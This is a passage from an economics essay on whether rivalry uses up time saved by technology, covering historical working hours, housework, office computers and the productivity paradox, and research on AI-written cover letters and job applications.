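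*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* offers another explanation for why law firms work their associates so hard. In its model, heavy workloads help firms find out sooner which associates would make good partners. If so, long hours show talent as well as willingness to work, and cutting everyone's hours would slow the search for partners. Associates could still prefer the cut, since they bear the burden of the long hours while the firm gets much of the benefit.

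Most workers are in a different position from these lawyers. *Work Hours Mismatch* (2024) uses administrative records from Washington state to infer how many hours people want from the jobs they move to. Actual hours differed from the hours workers wanted by about 15% on average and tended to be too short, with low-wage workers the most constrained in their hours. NBER's *Putting Price Tags on Alternative Work Arrangements* describes a field experiment with 7,000 job applicants, most of whom placed little or no value on choosing how many hours they worked and when.

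This is evidence against the idea that employers in general demand more hours than their staff want at their current wage. It is weaker evidence about Frank's spending race, which would itself make people want more hours. A worker who moves to a job with longer hours shows what she wants given how much everyone else earns.

### Which goods people compare

Competition to earn more reduces free time only if people compare incomes more than they compare time off. If people envied a neighbour's long holiday as much as his new car, they could gain as much standing by taking time off as by working overtime.

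Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in a 1998 paper by surveying 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the smaller income that put them ahead. In similar questions about other goods, people cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in vacation time.

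Later surveys found the same order but disagreed about how positional leisure is. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) questioned students in Costa Rica, who cared more about relative position for cars and housing than for holidays and insurance, but still cared about it for holidays. In a representative Swedish sample, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that income and cars were highly positional and that leisure might not be positional at all.

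Respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, and someone might choose the higher relative income for practical reasons, such as being able to outbid others for a house. About half of the Harvard respondents also chose to be richer even though it meant falling behind others. The surveys give good support to Frank's claim that comparison pulls people towards income and away from free time, but we can't tell from them how many hours comparison adds to anyone's week.

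### A century and a half of shorter hours

If competition alone determined working hours, they would hardly have changed. In Tullock's model, rivals spend a fixed share of the prize's value. If growth doubles both that value and hourly earnings, rivals spend twice as much money but work the same number of hours to earn it.

Annual hours per worker fell by roughly half between 1870 and 2000, to between 1,340 and 1,840, in the 12 countries covered by DataHub's *Working Hours*. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, estimate that hours worked per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year across 25 countries between 1870 and 1998. Workers got shorter days, a two-day weekend, paid leave and public holidays.

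Working hours fell unevenly across countries. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) compares Europe with the United States, Canada and Australia. Europeans worked longer weeks in 1870, but their hours then fell nearly twice as fast, and their weeks became shorter than the others' in the 1980s. They also had more days off from the start. By 2000, Germany's extra holidays accounted for 45% of the gap in annual hours between Germany and the United States. *Getting Out of the Rat Race* (Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck, 2022) examines why hours in rich countries have fallen so little since the early 1980s, and have sometimes risen.

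In the United States, average weekly hours per worker fell from 53 in 1900 to less than 38 in 2005. But a larger share of people had jobs by then, mostly because more women worked, so weekly hours per working-age person fell by only five or six. When Ramey and Francis also counted school, commuting and housework, the gain in leisure was much smaller.

| Hours per week in the US | 1900 | 1980 | 2005 |
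|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure, everyone aged 14 and over | 36.9 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Leisure, ages 25 to 54 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| Housework and childcare, women aged 25 to 54 | 50.4 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| Housework and childcare, men aged 25 to 54 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |

People between 25 and 54 had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900. They had gained nearly five hours a week by 1980 but then lost them. Older people's leisure grew much more over the century. Ramey and Francis estimate that total leisure over a lifetime rose by almost 50%, nearly all of it because people lived longer. Tabarrok told Lichtenberg that work took up about 30% of an American's life in 1870 and takes up about 10% now.

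### Explanations that don't need rivalry

A pay rise affects hours in two opposite ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect. It also makes each hour off more expensive in lost pay, which is the substitution effect. Boppart and Krusell argue that the long decline in hours is what happens when the income effect is slightly stronger. In their model, if productivity rises by a factor γ,

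hours change by a factor γ^(−ν), and consumption by a factor γ^(1−ν)

When the two effects cancel out, ν is zero and hours stay constant. Boppart and Krusell cite an estimate of 0.184 for ν. At that value, if wages grew 2% a year, hours would fall by about 0.37% a year, close to the historical rate.

By this formula, someone who worked 48 hours a week in 1930 would now work about 35 hours if living standards rose fourfold, and about 30 if they rose eightfold. Productivity would have to rise more than 500-fold for her to work the 15 hours Keynes forecast. Keynes was right that people would take some of the gain as leisure, but they took a much smaller share than he expected.

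This doesn't fully rule out rivalry as an explanation. Economists estimate ν from what people choose, and people who want to keep up with their neighbours will choose more income and less time off. So ν may be small partly because people care about their position. The formula describes how hours respond to pay, but it can't explain why people want the extra income.

Taxes may explain some of the differences in working hours between countries. The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that Americans worked 50% more than Germans, French and Italians because European taxes had reduced the reward for working, and that there had been no such gap in the early 1970s. Boppart and Krusell note that the timing of the American tax cuts of the 1980s roughly fits this explanation, since US hours seemed to be falling before then. But Huberman and Minns find that, at a given level of income, Americans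 were already working longer than Europeans around 1900, well before modern taxes. They suggest that low population density meant shorter commutes, which made it easier to go to work. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to challenge their methods and their scepticism about government limits on hours.

Unions and laws also shortened the working week in some places. After Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893, a series of reforms cut working hours. In the table for Ana and Ben, a legal limit of 40 hours would raise each one's expected gain from $20,000 to $50,000, so the success of such laws is consistent with a rat race. It is equally consistent with workers having lacked the bargaining power to get the hours they wanted. In North America, shorter hours seem to have come mainly from bargaining between workers and employers in competitive labour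 markets, which would have achieved little if everyone there had been in Ana's position.

The historical evidence for rivalry looks strongest in studies of inequality. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argued that people who work longer move up the pay scale, and that moving up is worth more where pay is more unequal. Huberman and Minns found that inequality was also associated with longer hours in the New World before 1913. However, Boppart and Krusell offer a simpler possible explanation for the United States after the late 1970s, which is that median wages hardly grew, so most workers had no pay rise to spend on time off.

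Better leisure options could raise or lower total working hours. They make free time more attractive, and Aguiar, Bils, Charles and Hurst, in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021), attribute a large part of the recent increase in young American men's leisure to better video games and recreational computing. But many leisure goods cost money, and someone who wants to travel or buy a boat has a reason to keep working.

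People may also work because they like it. In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis reproduce, Americans rated their enjoyment of work at 7 out of 10, a little below hobbies (7.3) and television (7.8) but far above cleaning the house (4.9). These are average ratings, and the fiftieth hour of work in a week is probably less enjoyable than the fifth. Still, if someone enjoys her job almost as much as her hobbies, competition isn't needed to explain why she hasn't cut her week to 15 hours.

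### Housework without a prize

Washing machines and vacuum cleaners saved time in the home, where nobody was competing for a contract or a promotion. In *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys of American women without paid jobs, who did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Time spent on laundry rose, even though machines now did the washing.

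The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained how this could happen in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Families changed their clothes more often and expected cleaner houses and more varied meals. Machines also took over work that husbands, children and servants used to do, such as carrying water and beating carpets, and left the housewife to do the rest alone.

Valerie Ramey later revised the estimates to represent all women, including those with jobs. By her figures, which Ramey and Francis use, women aged 25 to 54 did 50 hours of housework a week in 1900, 42 in 1960 and 31 in 2005. Their hours therefore fell as appliances spread, though some of the decline came from women taking paid jobs. Men's housework rose by almost 14 hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Averaged over everyone aged 14 and above, housework fell by only about half an hour a week over the same period.

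The higher standards of housework were mostly a rebound effect. If every family went back to washing its clothes half as often, many people would mind having dirty clothes, even if their neighbours' clothes were just as dirty. Some housework, such as tidying up before a visit, did serve appearances, and families would miss it less if everyone else stopped too. Whatever the motive, output rose a great deal while total hours hardly changed, even though families had no prize to win.

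### How much of the missing leisure rivalry explains

The average American worker's week was just under 38 hours in 2005, about 23 hours longer than the 15-hour week Keynes suggested. Boppart and Krusell's formula gives a week of 30 to 35 hours for someone who started at 48, so ordinary choices between income and time off could account for 15 to 20 hours of the difference. The remaining three to eight hours would come from everything else, including taxes, stagnant median pay and rivalry.

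This is a rough calculation, and rivalry's true share could be larger if concern for position helps keep ν small. But rivalry is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because hours fell by half while people kept competing for jobs and houses. Rivalry probably matters much more for associates at large law firms, whose employers count their hours when deciding whom to promote. It matters less for low-wage workers whose employers give them fewer hours than they want.

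## Word processors and desktop publishing in the office, 1975 to 2000

In the 1980s, researchers asked managers how much faster their staff worked on a new office computer system and how much more work the staff then did. The managers' answers help show where the saved time went, which average working hours can't show for a single machine.

### From the typing pool to the laser printer

In the early 1970s, "word processing" meant a way of organising typists. IBM encouraged companies to move typing from individual secretaries to a central pool of specialists, who used automatic typewriters that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. Typists could backspace and type over a mistake, and the machine then typed a clean copy at about 175 words a minute. One advocate expected a well-supervised pool to speed up the work by 500 to 1,000%. An operator in Illinois wrote to a trade magazine that the machines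 would lead to endless rewrites.

Word processors with screens went on sale in 1972, and a model that displayed a full page cost $18,000 in 1973. At that price, few firms could afford one for every secretary. Law firms were the most eager buyers because they constantly revise long documents. In the 1980s, cheaper personal computers moved word processing from the typing pool to departmental secretaries, and then to managers who had previously dictated their letters.

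Word-processed documents still looked typed. A company that wanted a manual or brochure to look printed usually paid a typesetter, until Aldus released PageMaker in 1985. PageMaker let people arrange text and pictures on the screen of an Apple Macintosh and print the page on a laser printer. Paul Brainerd, who founded Aldus, coined the term "desktop publishing", according to GeekWire. In the Computer History Museum's *Brainerd, Paul oral history*, he describes the industry as a three-legged stool: PageMaker, the Macintosh and PostScript, Adobe's language for describing a page to a printer.

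*Desktop Publishing* (Wax, 1986) priced PageMaker at $495 and a professional typesetting machine at $29,950. A complete desktop system cost about $10,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top*. The table compares document costs before and after electronic publishing, using figures from BusinessWeek's *Now the Print Shop Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (1986), Butler Cox's consultancy report *Desktop Publishing* (1987) and the computing columnist Thornburg.

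| Item | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Page of a technical document (BusinessWeek) | $300 | Less than $150 |
| Typeset page at an IBM subsidiary (Butler Cox) | $50 | $32 |
| Presentation slide (Butler Cox) | $30 to $50 | About $1 |
| 100-page manual (Thornburg) | Several thousand dollars and several weeks | A day or two, after buying a laser printer |

These savings aren't strictly comparable. The IBM subsidiary replaced an outside contractor with its own mainframe system, not desktop machines, and the $1 cost per slide covers film and developing but not the designer's time. Still, firms with a lot to print could save money quickly. A software company that had been sending out 15,000 to 20,000 pages a year for typesetting told The Christian Science Monitor that it recovered its costs between January and August.

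Some of the typesetter's work moved to people with less practice at it. Wax laid out his own article on a home computer, and the first page took him hours of trial and error.

### How polish became a requirement

Companies bought desktop publishing mainly to improve how their documents looked, according to Butler Cox, although many also expected to save money. They were producing so much paper that a document had to stand out to be read. Of the more than 200 European organisations in Butler Cox's survey, 29% already used desktop publishing and 85% expected to by 1990. Typesetting makes a proposal stand out while most rivals send typed ones, but once most proposals are typeset, it only keeps a proposal from looking careless.

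Designers competing for clients went through this change early. They used to pitch with marker sketches, which clients understood to be rough ideas. CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006) recalls that designers with desktop publishing began to bring mock-ups that looked almost finished, and that these won them jobs. Clients took the polish as a sign of skill and commitment for as long as they greatly overestimated the time it required. Some designers used the time they saved to mock up more ideas for the same pitch.

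Berry, the former McKinsey consultant, remembers an office with more graphic artists than consultants, because making slides that amazed clients took so many artists. He suggests that it has been a long time since a slide deck amazed anyone.

These recollections from people in the business don't include measurements of anyone's hours. They also describe savings that escalation did not use up. One New York advertising agency cut its typesetting bill by $100,000 in its first year with desktop publishing. Some older typographers admitted privately that half their billings had come from authors' changes to their text, and much of that income disappeared when customers could make the changes themselves.

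### What happened to the time saved

The best figures on hours and workload come from the sociologist Paul Attewell's *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (1994), which reviewed the research of the 1980s and added results from his own study of 187 firms in the New York area. Attewell asked managers about specific computer applications, such as systems for paying invoices or entering orders. Across the 489 applications with complete data, output per worker rose by an average of 78% compared with the previous technology, and the volume of work rose by 76%.

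The labour needed is the volume of work divided by output per worker:

1.76 / 1.78 = 0.99

So the firms needed about 1% less labour than before. If the volume of work had stayed the same, they would have needed 44% less (1/1.78, or 56%, of the original labour).

This calculation is rough because it divides one average by another, and both rest on managers' estimates. But the changes in jobs were also small. Staffing fell in 19% of the applications Attewell studied, rose in 20% and stayed the same in 61%. Net employment at the firms grew by 1.3%. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had forecast that automation would eliminate millions of jobs.

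Not all of the 76% counts as an absorbed gain. If a firm's order-entry system handled more orders because the firm had more customers, that was ordinary growth. Attewell believes that much of the extra work was paperwork, and he points out that American offices' use of paper had grown twice as fast as the economy since 1979. Finding out whether this work was worth doing requires assessing its results, as two of the studies he reviewed did.

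Stuart Card and colleagues at Xerox found that people writing on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand. Some changes corrected errors or adjusted margins and typefaces, but most of the extra ones refined the text. Independent experts in composition judged that fewer than half of these refinements made the text easier to understand. The word-processed documents were no better overall than the handwritten ones.

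Brian Pentland studied more than a thousand US Internal Revenue Service auditors who had laptops. Those who used the software more did not report working faster, but they did report doing better work. In the case files, Pentland found that no software feature was associated with faster work, several were associated with slower work, and the measured quality of the audits was no higher. Many auditors believed that a word-processed report carried more authority and would persuade taxpayers to accept an unfavourable result, but word processing had no effect on the outcome.

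The auditors used word processing more in large and disputed cases, which probably take longer anyway, so the software may not have caused all of the slowness. The mix of cases is less likely to explain the mistaken belief about quality. People may have kept polishing when it gained them nothing because each of them thought it was working.

### Extra work without a rival

Card's writers were not competing with anyone, but they still revised five times as much. Attewell saw the same behaviour in offices, where staff chose typefaces for routine messages and programmers rewrote untidy code that already worked. He attributes it mainly to pride in the work. If people enjoyed the polishing, they received part of the saving as something close to leisure. He adds that a document's appearance affects its authority in a bureaucracy, so some of the polishing probably helped people compete for attention.

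Ordinary demand can also increase the volume of work. When drafts take less effort, people write more of them, and when software makes technical drawings easier, engineers produce more drawings before they settle on a design. People similarly use an air conditioner more when it costs less to run, but they pay for the electricity, whereas most firms let their staff use computers without charging them. Someone who emails six colleagues spends almost no effort on the extra copies, but each colleague spends time reading one. Much of the extra use may therefore have been wasteful even where nobody was competing.

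Managers also wanted more reports. In one industry, more than half of information technology spending went to systems such as email and accounting rather than to taking orders or winning customers. The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, although Attewell can link only some of that growth to computers.

Managers told Attewell that the data made them feel more in control, but experiments with spreadsheets showed that this feeling is weak evidence of better decisions. Fred Davis, Jeffrey Kottemann and their colleagues gave managers and business students a production-scheduling problem and let some of them use a spreadsheet to try out different plans. Those with the spreadsheet did no better than those without it, and in some experiments did worse, but they believed it had helped. They continued to overrate it even after the researchers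 told them about its limits. Other studies of such tools had mixed results, and a few found that the tools improved decisions.

Managers used some reports to compete for company funds. In several firms, a manager who wanted new machinery had to support the request with spreadsheet forecasts and charts, often prepared at home in the evening, where a previous generation might have sent a short memo. If the company's investment budget is fixed, better charts help one manager's request at the expense of another's. The forecasts may also help the company choose better machines, so some of the extra work was probably useful. Gibbs, in *Taking Computers to Task*, mentions a report that Sun Microsystems banned its managers from making fancy slides for meetings. Because such a ban applies to everyone, no manager falls behind by complying.

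Staff also lost time learning new software. The average application in Attewell's New York study was only three or four years old, and an office might move its typists from Wang machines to WordStar and then to WordPerfect within a decade. Competition among software companies caused part of this loss. The people who chose software for a firm often didn't use it themselves, so they compared lists of features. Trade reviewers did the same, and Microsoft's usability manager gave this to Gibbs as the reason each version of the company's programs had hundreds more features than the last. He conceded that the additions made it harder for people to find the function they needed.

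### Competing for customers

American Hospital Supply, a distributor of medical supplies, became a favourite business-school example of how to gain market share with computers. It put ordering terminals in hospitals' purchasing departments and later gave the hospitals software to manage their stock. Ordering became easier, deliveries came faster, and customers stayed loyal.

| American Hospital Supply | 1974 | 1979 | 1984 |
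|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $915 million | $1,928 million | $3,448 million |
| Gross profit as a share of sales | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Operating expenses as a share of sales | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Operating earnings as a share of sales | 9.1% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Earnings after tax | $42 million | $100 million | $238 million |

The company's sales nearly quadrupled in ten years, but it still spent the same share of revenue on running the business. Attewell concludes that the company grew by taking customers from rivals and did not become more efficient. The first consultant to get AI could likewise take clients from rivals.

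The ratios don't fully prove his point. If a company cuts its costs and prices by the same proportion, its ratios stay the same even though it has become more efficient. After-tax earnings also rose from 4.6% to 6.9% of sales. And hospitals got better service, which the company's accounts don't measure.

Banks went further through this cycle with cash machines. Customers liked the machines so much that every consumer bank soon had to have them. Once every bank had them, none could easily charge for their use, so the machines brought in no large new profits. Banks couldn't employ fewer tellers either, because customers began to withdraw smaller sums more often. In a statistical study of financial services, Richard Franke found that cash machines were associated with a fall in output per dollar of capital.

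As in other cases of escalation, the banks' investment in cash machines left them about where they had started relative to one another. But competition passed much of the gain to customers, who could now get money at midnight. If every bank removed half its machines, many people would miss them. Someone who saw only the firms' accounts could not tell this case from one in which ten consultants write longer proposals.

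Insurance companies bought computers partly to cope with other people's use of them. In the early 1970s, hospitals and doctors began to use computers for billing, and patients sent in far more duplicate bills. Clerks checking claims by hand struggled to avoid paying twice for the same treatment, so insurers computerised the work. The hospitals had added to the insurers' work without competing with them.

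The same insurers also competed with each other for clients. Employers who paid for their workers' health insurance began to ask for detailed spending breakdowns, and insurers that couldn't provide them lost clients to those that could. If employers used the breakdowns to control their costs, some of this extra output was worthwhile.

Hospitals' own paperwork also grew. Gibbs cites figures from Paul Strassmann, a former chief information officer at Xerox, which imply that American hospitals had 0.3 administrative employees for each patient in a bed in 1968 and 1.4 in 1992. Shorter stays explain part of the increase, because a hospital has to admit, bill and discharge more people to keep the same number of beds full. Changes in insurance rules probably added to it.

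In 1988, Martin Baily and Alok Chakrabarti proposed that competition may have led firms to spend the savings from office computers on extra sales staff. They built an economic model in which stronger competition led firms to hire more people in marketing, sales and service. Attewell checked this explanation against employment figures for manufacturing, finance and services between 1982 and 1988, and rejected it because sales jobs had grown much less than managers' jobs. His figures count only people with sales occupations, so they would leave out a manager who spent her week preparing bids, or money spent on terminals for placing orders instead of on salaries. They do show that hiring more sales staff was not the main use of the savings.

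Peter Weill compared different kinds of computer spending at 33 businesses that made valves. Businesses that spent more on routine transactions, such as taking orders and paying bills, earned a better return on their assets. Those that spent more on systems meant to win sales generally performed no better, and in the short term did worse on two measures. This could be because rivals' investments cancelled each other out, or because the systems didn't work. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

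### The productivity paradox and its end

By the late 1980s, economists were asking why so much spending on computers had done so little for productivity, a puzzle that became known as the productivity paradox. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Stephen Roach of Morgan Stanley calculated that output per white-collar worker in American services was no higher in 1987 than in the mid-1960s. Gary Loveman studied 60 large manufacturing businesses in the US and Europe and found no evidence that their computers had made them much more productive.

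Rivalry was only one possible reason that computers seemed to add little to national productivity. Official statistics may have missed improvements such as faster service and a wider choice of products. Computers were also a small part of firms' equipment, so even a good return on them would have had little effect on the national figures. The historian of technology Paul David compared them with electric motors, which did little for productivity until factories rearranged their production lines some 40 years after the first power stations.

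There were signs of savings even then. Paul Osterman found that between 1972 and 1978, when an industry's stock of computers rose by 10%, its clerical employment fell by 1.8%, after allowing for changes in output and wages. In the 1990s, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found much larger benefits. In a study of 367 large firms, they estimated that computers earned a gross return of 81%, more than 13 times the return on other capital. Roach objected that they had credited computers with the effects of successful firms' other strengths. Brynjolfsson disagreed, but accepted that the net return is much lower because computers lose value quickly and have many hidden costs.

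A high return to one firm doesn't rule out escalation. A company that wins customers from its rivals can keep its warehouses and staff busier, so its productivity rises while theirs falls. National figures include both the winners and the losers, so they better show whether firms gained overall.

Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, and by about 2.5% a year over the rest of the 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to making and using information technology. Three years earlier, Sichel had written that computing's contribution was unlikely to rise much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the productivity gains from computers at individual firms were up to five times larger over five to seven years than over a single year, and argued that firms needed the time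 to reorganise their work around the computers.

The number of typists in the United States also fell, from close to a million in the early 1980s to a few hundred thousand two decades later. Not all the typing time was freed, because managers and professionals now typed many of their own documents. Attewell points out that it can cost a firm more to have an executive type a memo than to give it to a secretary, even if the executive finishes it sooner.

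The productivity revival is strong evidence against the idea that competition or paperwork permanently used up what computers saved. It is weaker evidence about documents, because the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the acceleration to six sectors, including retailing, wholesaling and the manufacture of computers and chips. It found no acceleration in retail banking, despite heavy spending on technology. An economy can gain a great deal from better stock control even if its consultants spend as much time on slides as before.

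The timing also ran opposite to the contest model, in which early savings vanish as rivals catch up. Researchers found that office computers produced few savings in the first decades and larger ones later, after firms had changed how they worked. Anyone who had studied only the years up to 1990 would have wrongly concluded that the savings were permanently lost, when they were long delayed.

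## AI-written job applications

A chatbot can write an applicant's cover letter, which changes what an employer learns from reading it. Word processors made letters look better, but applicants still had to write them.

### What a tailored letter showed

To tailor a cover letter, an applicant has to read the job post, work out what the employer needs and explain how she would provide it. This takes less effort for people who could do the job well, so a tailored letter used to signal ability.

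Two teams of economists have tested this on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers around the world apply with a price and a brief letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter engaged with its job post, and click records to measure how long workers took to apply after opening the post.

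Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, workers took an average of 1.47 minutes per application. Even so, when the same worker spent longer, her letter was usually better tailored, and workers who won a job were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating if they had spent longer on the application. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26, when the average price was $149. Employers paid no detectable premium for correct English or a professional tone. They seem to have wanted evidence that the worker had read the job post and thought about it.

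### Letters at one click

On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that writes a letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) compared workers with and without access from January to September 2023. The study covered 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, or about 51 bids per job. It measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

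Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. That average includes many letters written without the button, and using it raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers with access also got 5% more callbacks, which on this site are private chats opened by the employer. This gain, 0.38 percentage points on a base of 7.4%, is fragile because it could disappear if the two groups' callback rates had been diverging for other reasons. Such a divergence is possible because workers with access had been bidding far more often than the others, and GPT-4 had come out only a month before the button.

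The change in how employers treated letters is much clearer. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers reacted within a month, and those who had recently hired on the site reacted most. The button had helped weak writers more than good ones, so employers could tell less about an applicant from a well-tailored letter.

Employers also gave less credit for tailoring to workers who hadn't used the button. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for other letters. A worker who still wrote every letter herself therefore got less for the same effort, because employers couldn't be sure that she had written them.

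Employers relied more on workers' reputations instead. The link between callbacks and the site's score for past work and reviews grew by 22%, though the score's link with final offers hardly changed. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a finished project stayed about the same, as did the prices workers asked and employers paid. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that employers found a workable substitute for letters. They may be right, but employers could also have kept hiring at the same rate while choosing less suitable people who still finished the job.

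Few workers spent the time they saved editing the letter. They sent more than three-quarters of the letters written with the button within a minute of clicking it. Those who edited for about three minutes longer were 0.29 percentage points more likely to get an offer, compared with an average of 0.44%. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have helped.

### A simulated market without letters

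Galdin and Silbert followed the site for longer and found that by spring 2024, employers valued one standard deviation more tailoring about as much as a $15 lower price, down from $26. Letters no longer predicted who would do the job well. They couldn't tell from these figures whether employers were hiring less able people, so they built a model of the market to estimate this.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest pay the worker would accept for the job. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability and cost from data from before ChatGPT on the prices workers asked and the time they spent on letters. They then simulated the same market with letters that take no effort to write and give employers no information. In the simulation, workers compete only on price, and employers judge ability from other information, such as reputation and country.

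| | Simulated loss of the signal | Actual change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | Down 19% | Unknown |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14% | Unknown |
| Average winning price | Down 5% | Down 5% |
| Share of jobs filled | Down 1.5% | Down 3% |
| Workers' surplus (pay minus costs) | Down 4% | Unknown |
| Employers' surplus | Up less than 1% | Unknown |

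In the simulation, workers no longer spend any time on letters, but they still end up worse off because that time was worth little. Before ChatGPT, a typical coding job drew 29 applications that took 1.47 minutes each, or about 43 minutes in total, and the winner earned about $113. Without informative letters, workers have to compete harder on price, and they lose more in pay than they gain from the time saved. Employers pay less but get less able workers, so they end up about as well off as before.

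Able workers lose most because they can't cut their prices as far. Their costs tend to be higher, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. Employers hire able, expensive workers 24% less often. They hire the least able, most expensive workers 39% more often, though still rarely.

The ten consultants in the earlier example put in effort worth 90% of the prize, so they had much to gain if everyone stopped writing. Applicants on Freelancer.com had been putting in very little. Employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, on jobs that paid about $110. When applicants differ this much and the signal takes so little effort, losing it does more harm than good.

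The harm from AI-written letters depends on whether reputation can replace letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used to reveal. If so, the shift to reputation that Cui and colleagues found would not have helped employers much. However, Galdin and Silbert infer ability from effort on letters instead of measuring it at work, so their estimate assumes that abler workers put in more effort. Their simulation also doesn't let employers add a new test or a trial project, so the 19% and 14% are best read as what would happen if letters became worthless and nothing replaced them.

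The match in winning prices only weakly supports the model. Prices may have fallen because many more people were applying, and Cui and colleagues found no drop around the launch of the button.

### When AI makes letters more informative

AI could also help employers tell applicants apart, if it improved experts' letters more than other people's. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a letter as

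quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

Everyone chooses the same effort in the model, so effort doesn't help the employer. What matters is how the boost varies with expertise. Let E, B and C be the variances of expertise, boost and chance, and let K be the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI. The share of the differences in expertise that an employer can infer from letters is then

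(E + K)² / [E × (E + B + 2K + C)]

Without AI, B and K are zero, so if E and C are both 1, the employer can infer half of the differences in expertise. If AI raises B to 2 and experts and novices gain equally on average, K stays at zero and the share falls to a quarter, because the employer can't tell expertise from skill with a chatbot. If experts gain more, so that K is 1 with B still at 2, the share rises to two-thirds.

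Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience in the field, who knew which texts had involved ChatGPT, then guessed which authors were experts. Their errors rose by 4 to 9% when ChatGPT had been used. They put the average chance that an author was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so they weren't gullible, but they found it harder to tell which authors were experts when ChatGPT was involved. They were also willing to pay slightly more for an independent check, such as a background investigation ($39 rather than $37).

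The opposite happened with authors from countries where English isn't the main language. ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts knew the English terms of their field, so they could guide the chatbot and check what it wrote. Current models handle other languages much better than ChatGPT did in 2023, so the experts' advantage may have shrunk.

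Better letters don't necessarily lead to more interviews either. In *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote an application letter to one of four large employers, including Philips and PwC. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the firms, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the ChatGPT group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, but were no more inclined to interview that group. The weakest letters improved most. ChatGPT mostly improved the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared about clear writing and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. It removed over a third of the language errors, but it also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

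The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect on interviews, and the students used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model might well write a convincing account of someone's motives. The second part of the study should stay relevant for longer. Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of the letters to another 401 recruiters, who did no better than chance at identifying those written with ChatGPT's help. When told which these were, the recruiters favoured good letters written unaided. So recruiters would reward unaided writing if they could recognise it, but an applicant has no easy way to prove that she wrote her own letter.

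*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* reports much better results from an earlier trial. In 2021, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave some of nearly half a million job seekers a tool that corrected their résumés but did not write them. Employers hired job seekers who got the tool 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them afterwards. Correcting errors probably made it easier for employers to see what an applicant could do, whereas a chatbot can also supply the content.

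The 8% is also an advantage over people who didn't have the tool. If everyone had it, employers would not hire 8% more people, but they might still make better choices because they could read everyone's résumé more easily.

### Three hundred applications per hire

Applicants for ordinary jobs now compete with many more people. At companies using Ashby's recruiting software, applications per hire tripled between 2021 and 2024 and stayed above 300 throughout 2025, according to Ashby's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026). By August 2026 the number had fallen slightly to 291, compared with about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* (2026) reports that Greenhouse, another software firm, found the average candidate sent 239% more applications than when ChatGPT came out.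 Some candidates pay for services that apply on their behalf overnight.

Other factors besides AI have raised the number of applications per hire. Before chatbots were common, job sites already had one-click apply buttons, and applications per hire had begun to rise. Hiring has also fallen. Gem, whose *Benchmarks Report 2026* draws on 1.2 million hires, says it was still 30% below its 2021 level. If the number of applications had stayed the same, that drop alone would have raised applications per hire by 43%. That isn't enough to explain a tripling, but people who can't find work also have a reason to apply more widely, with or without AI.

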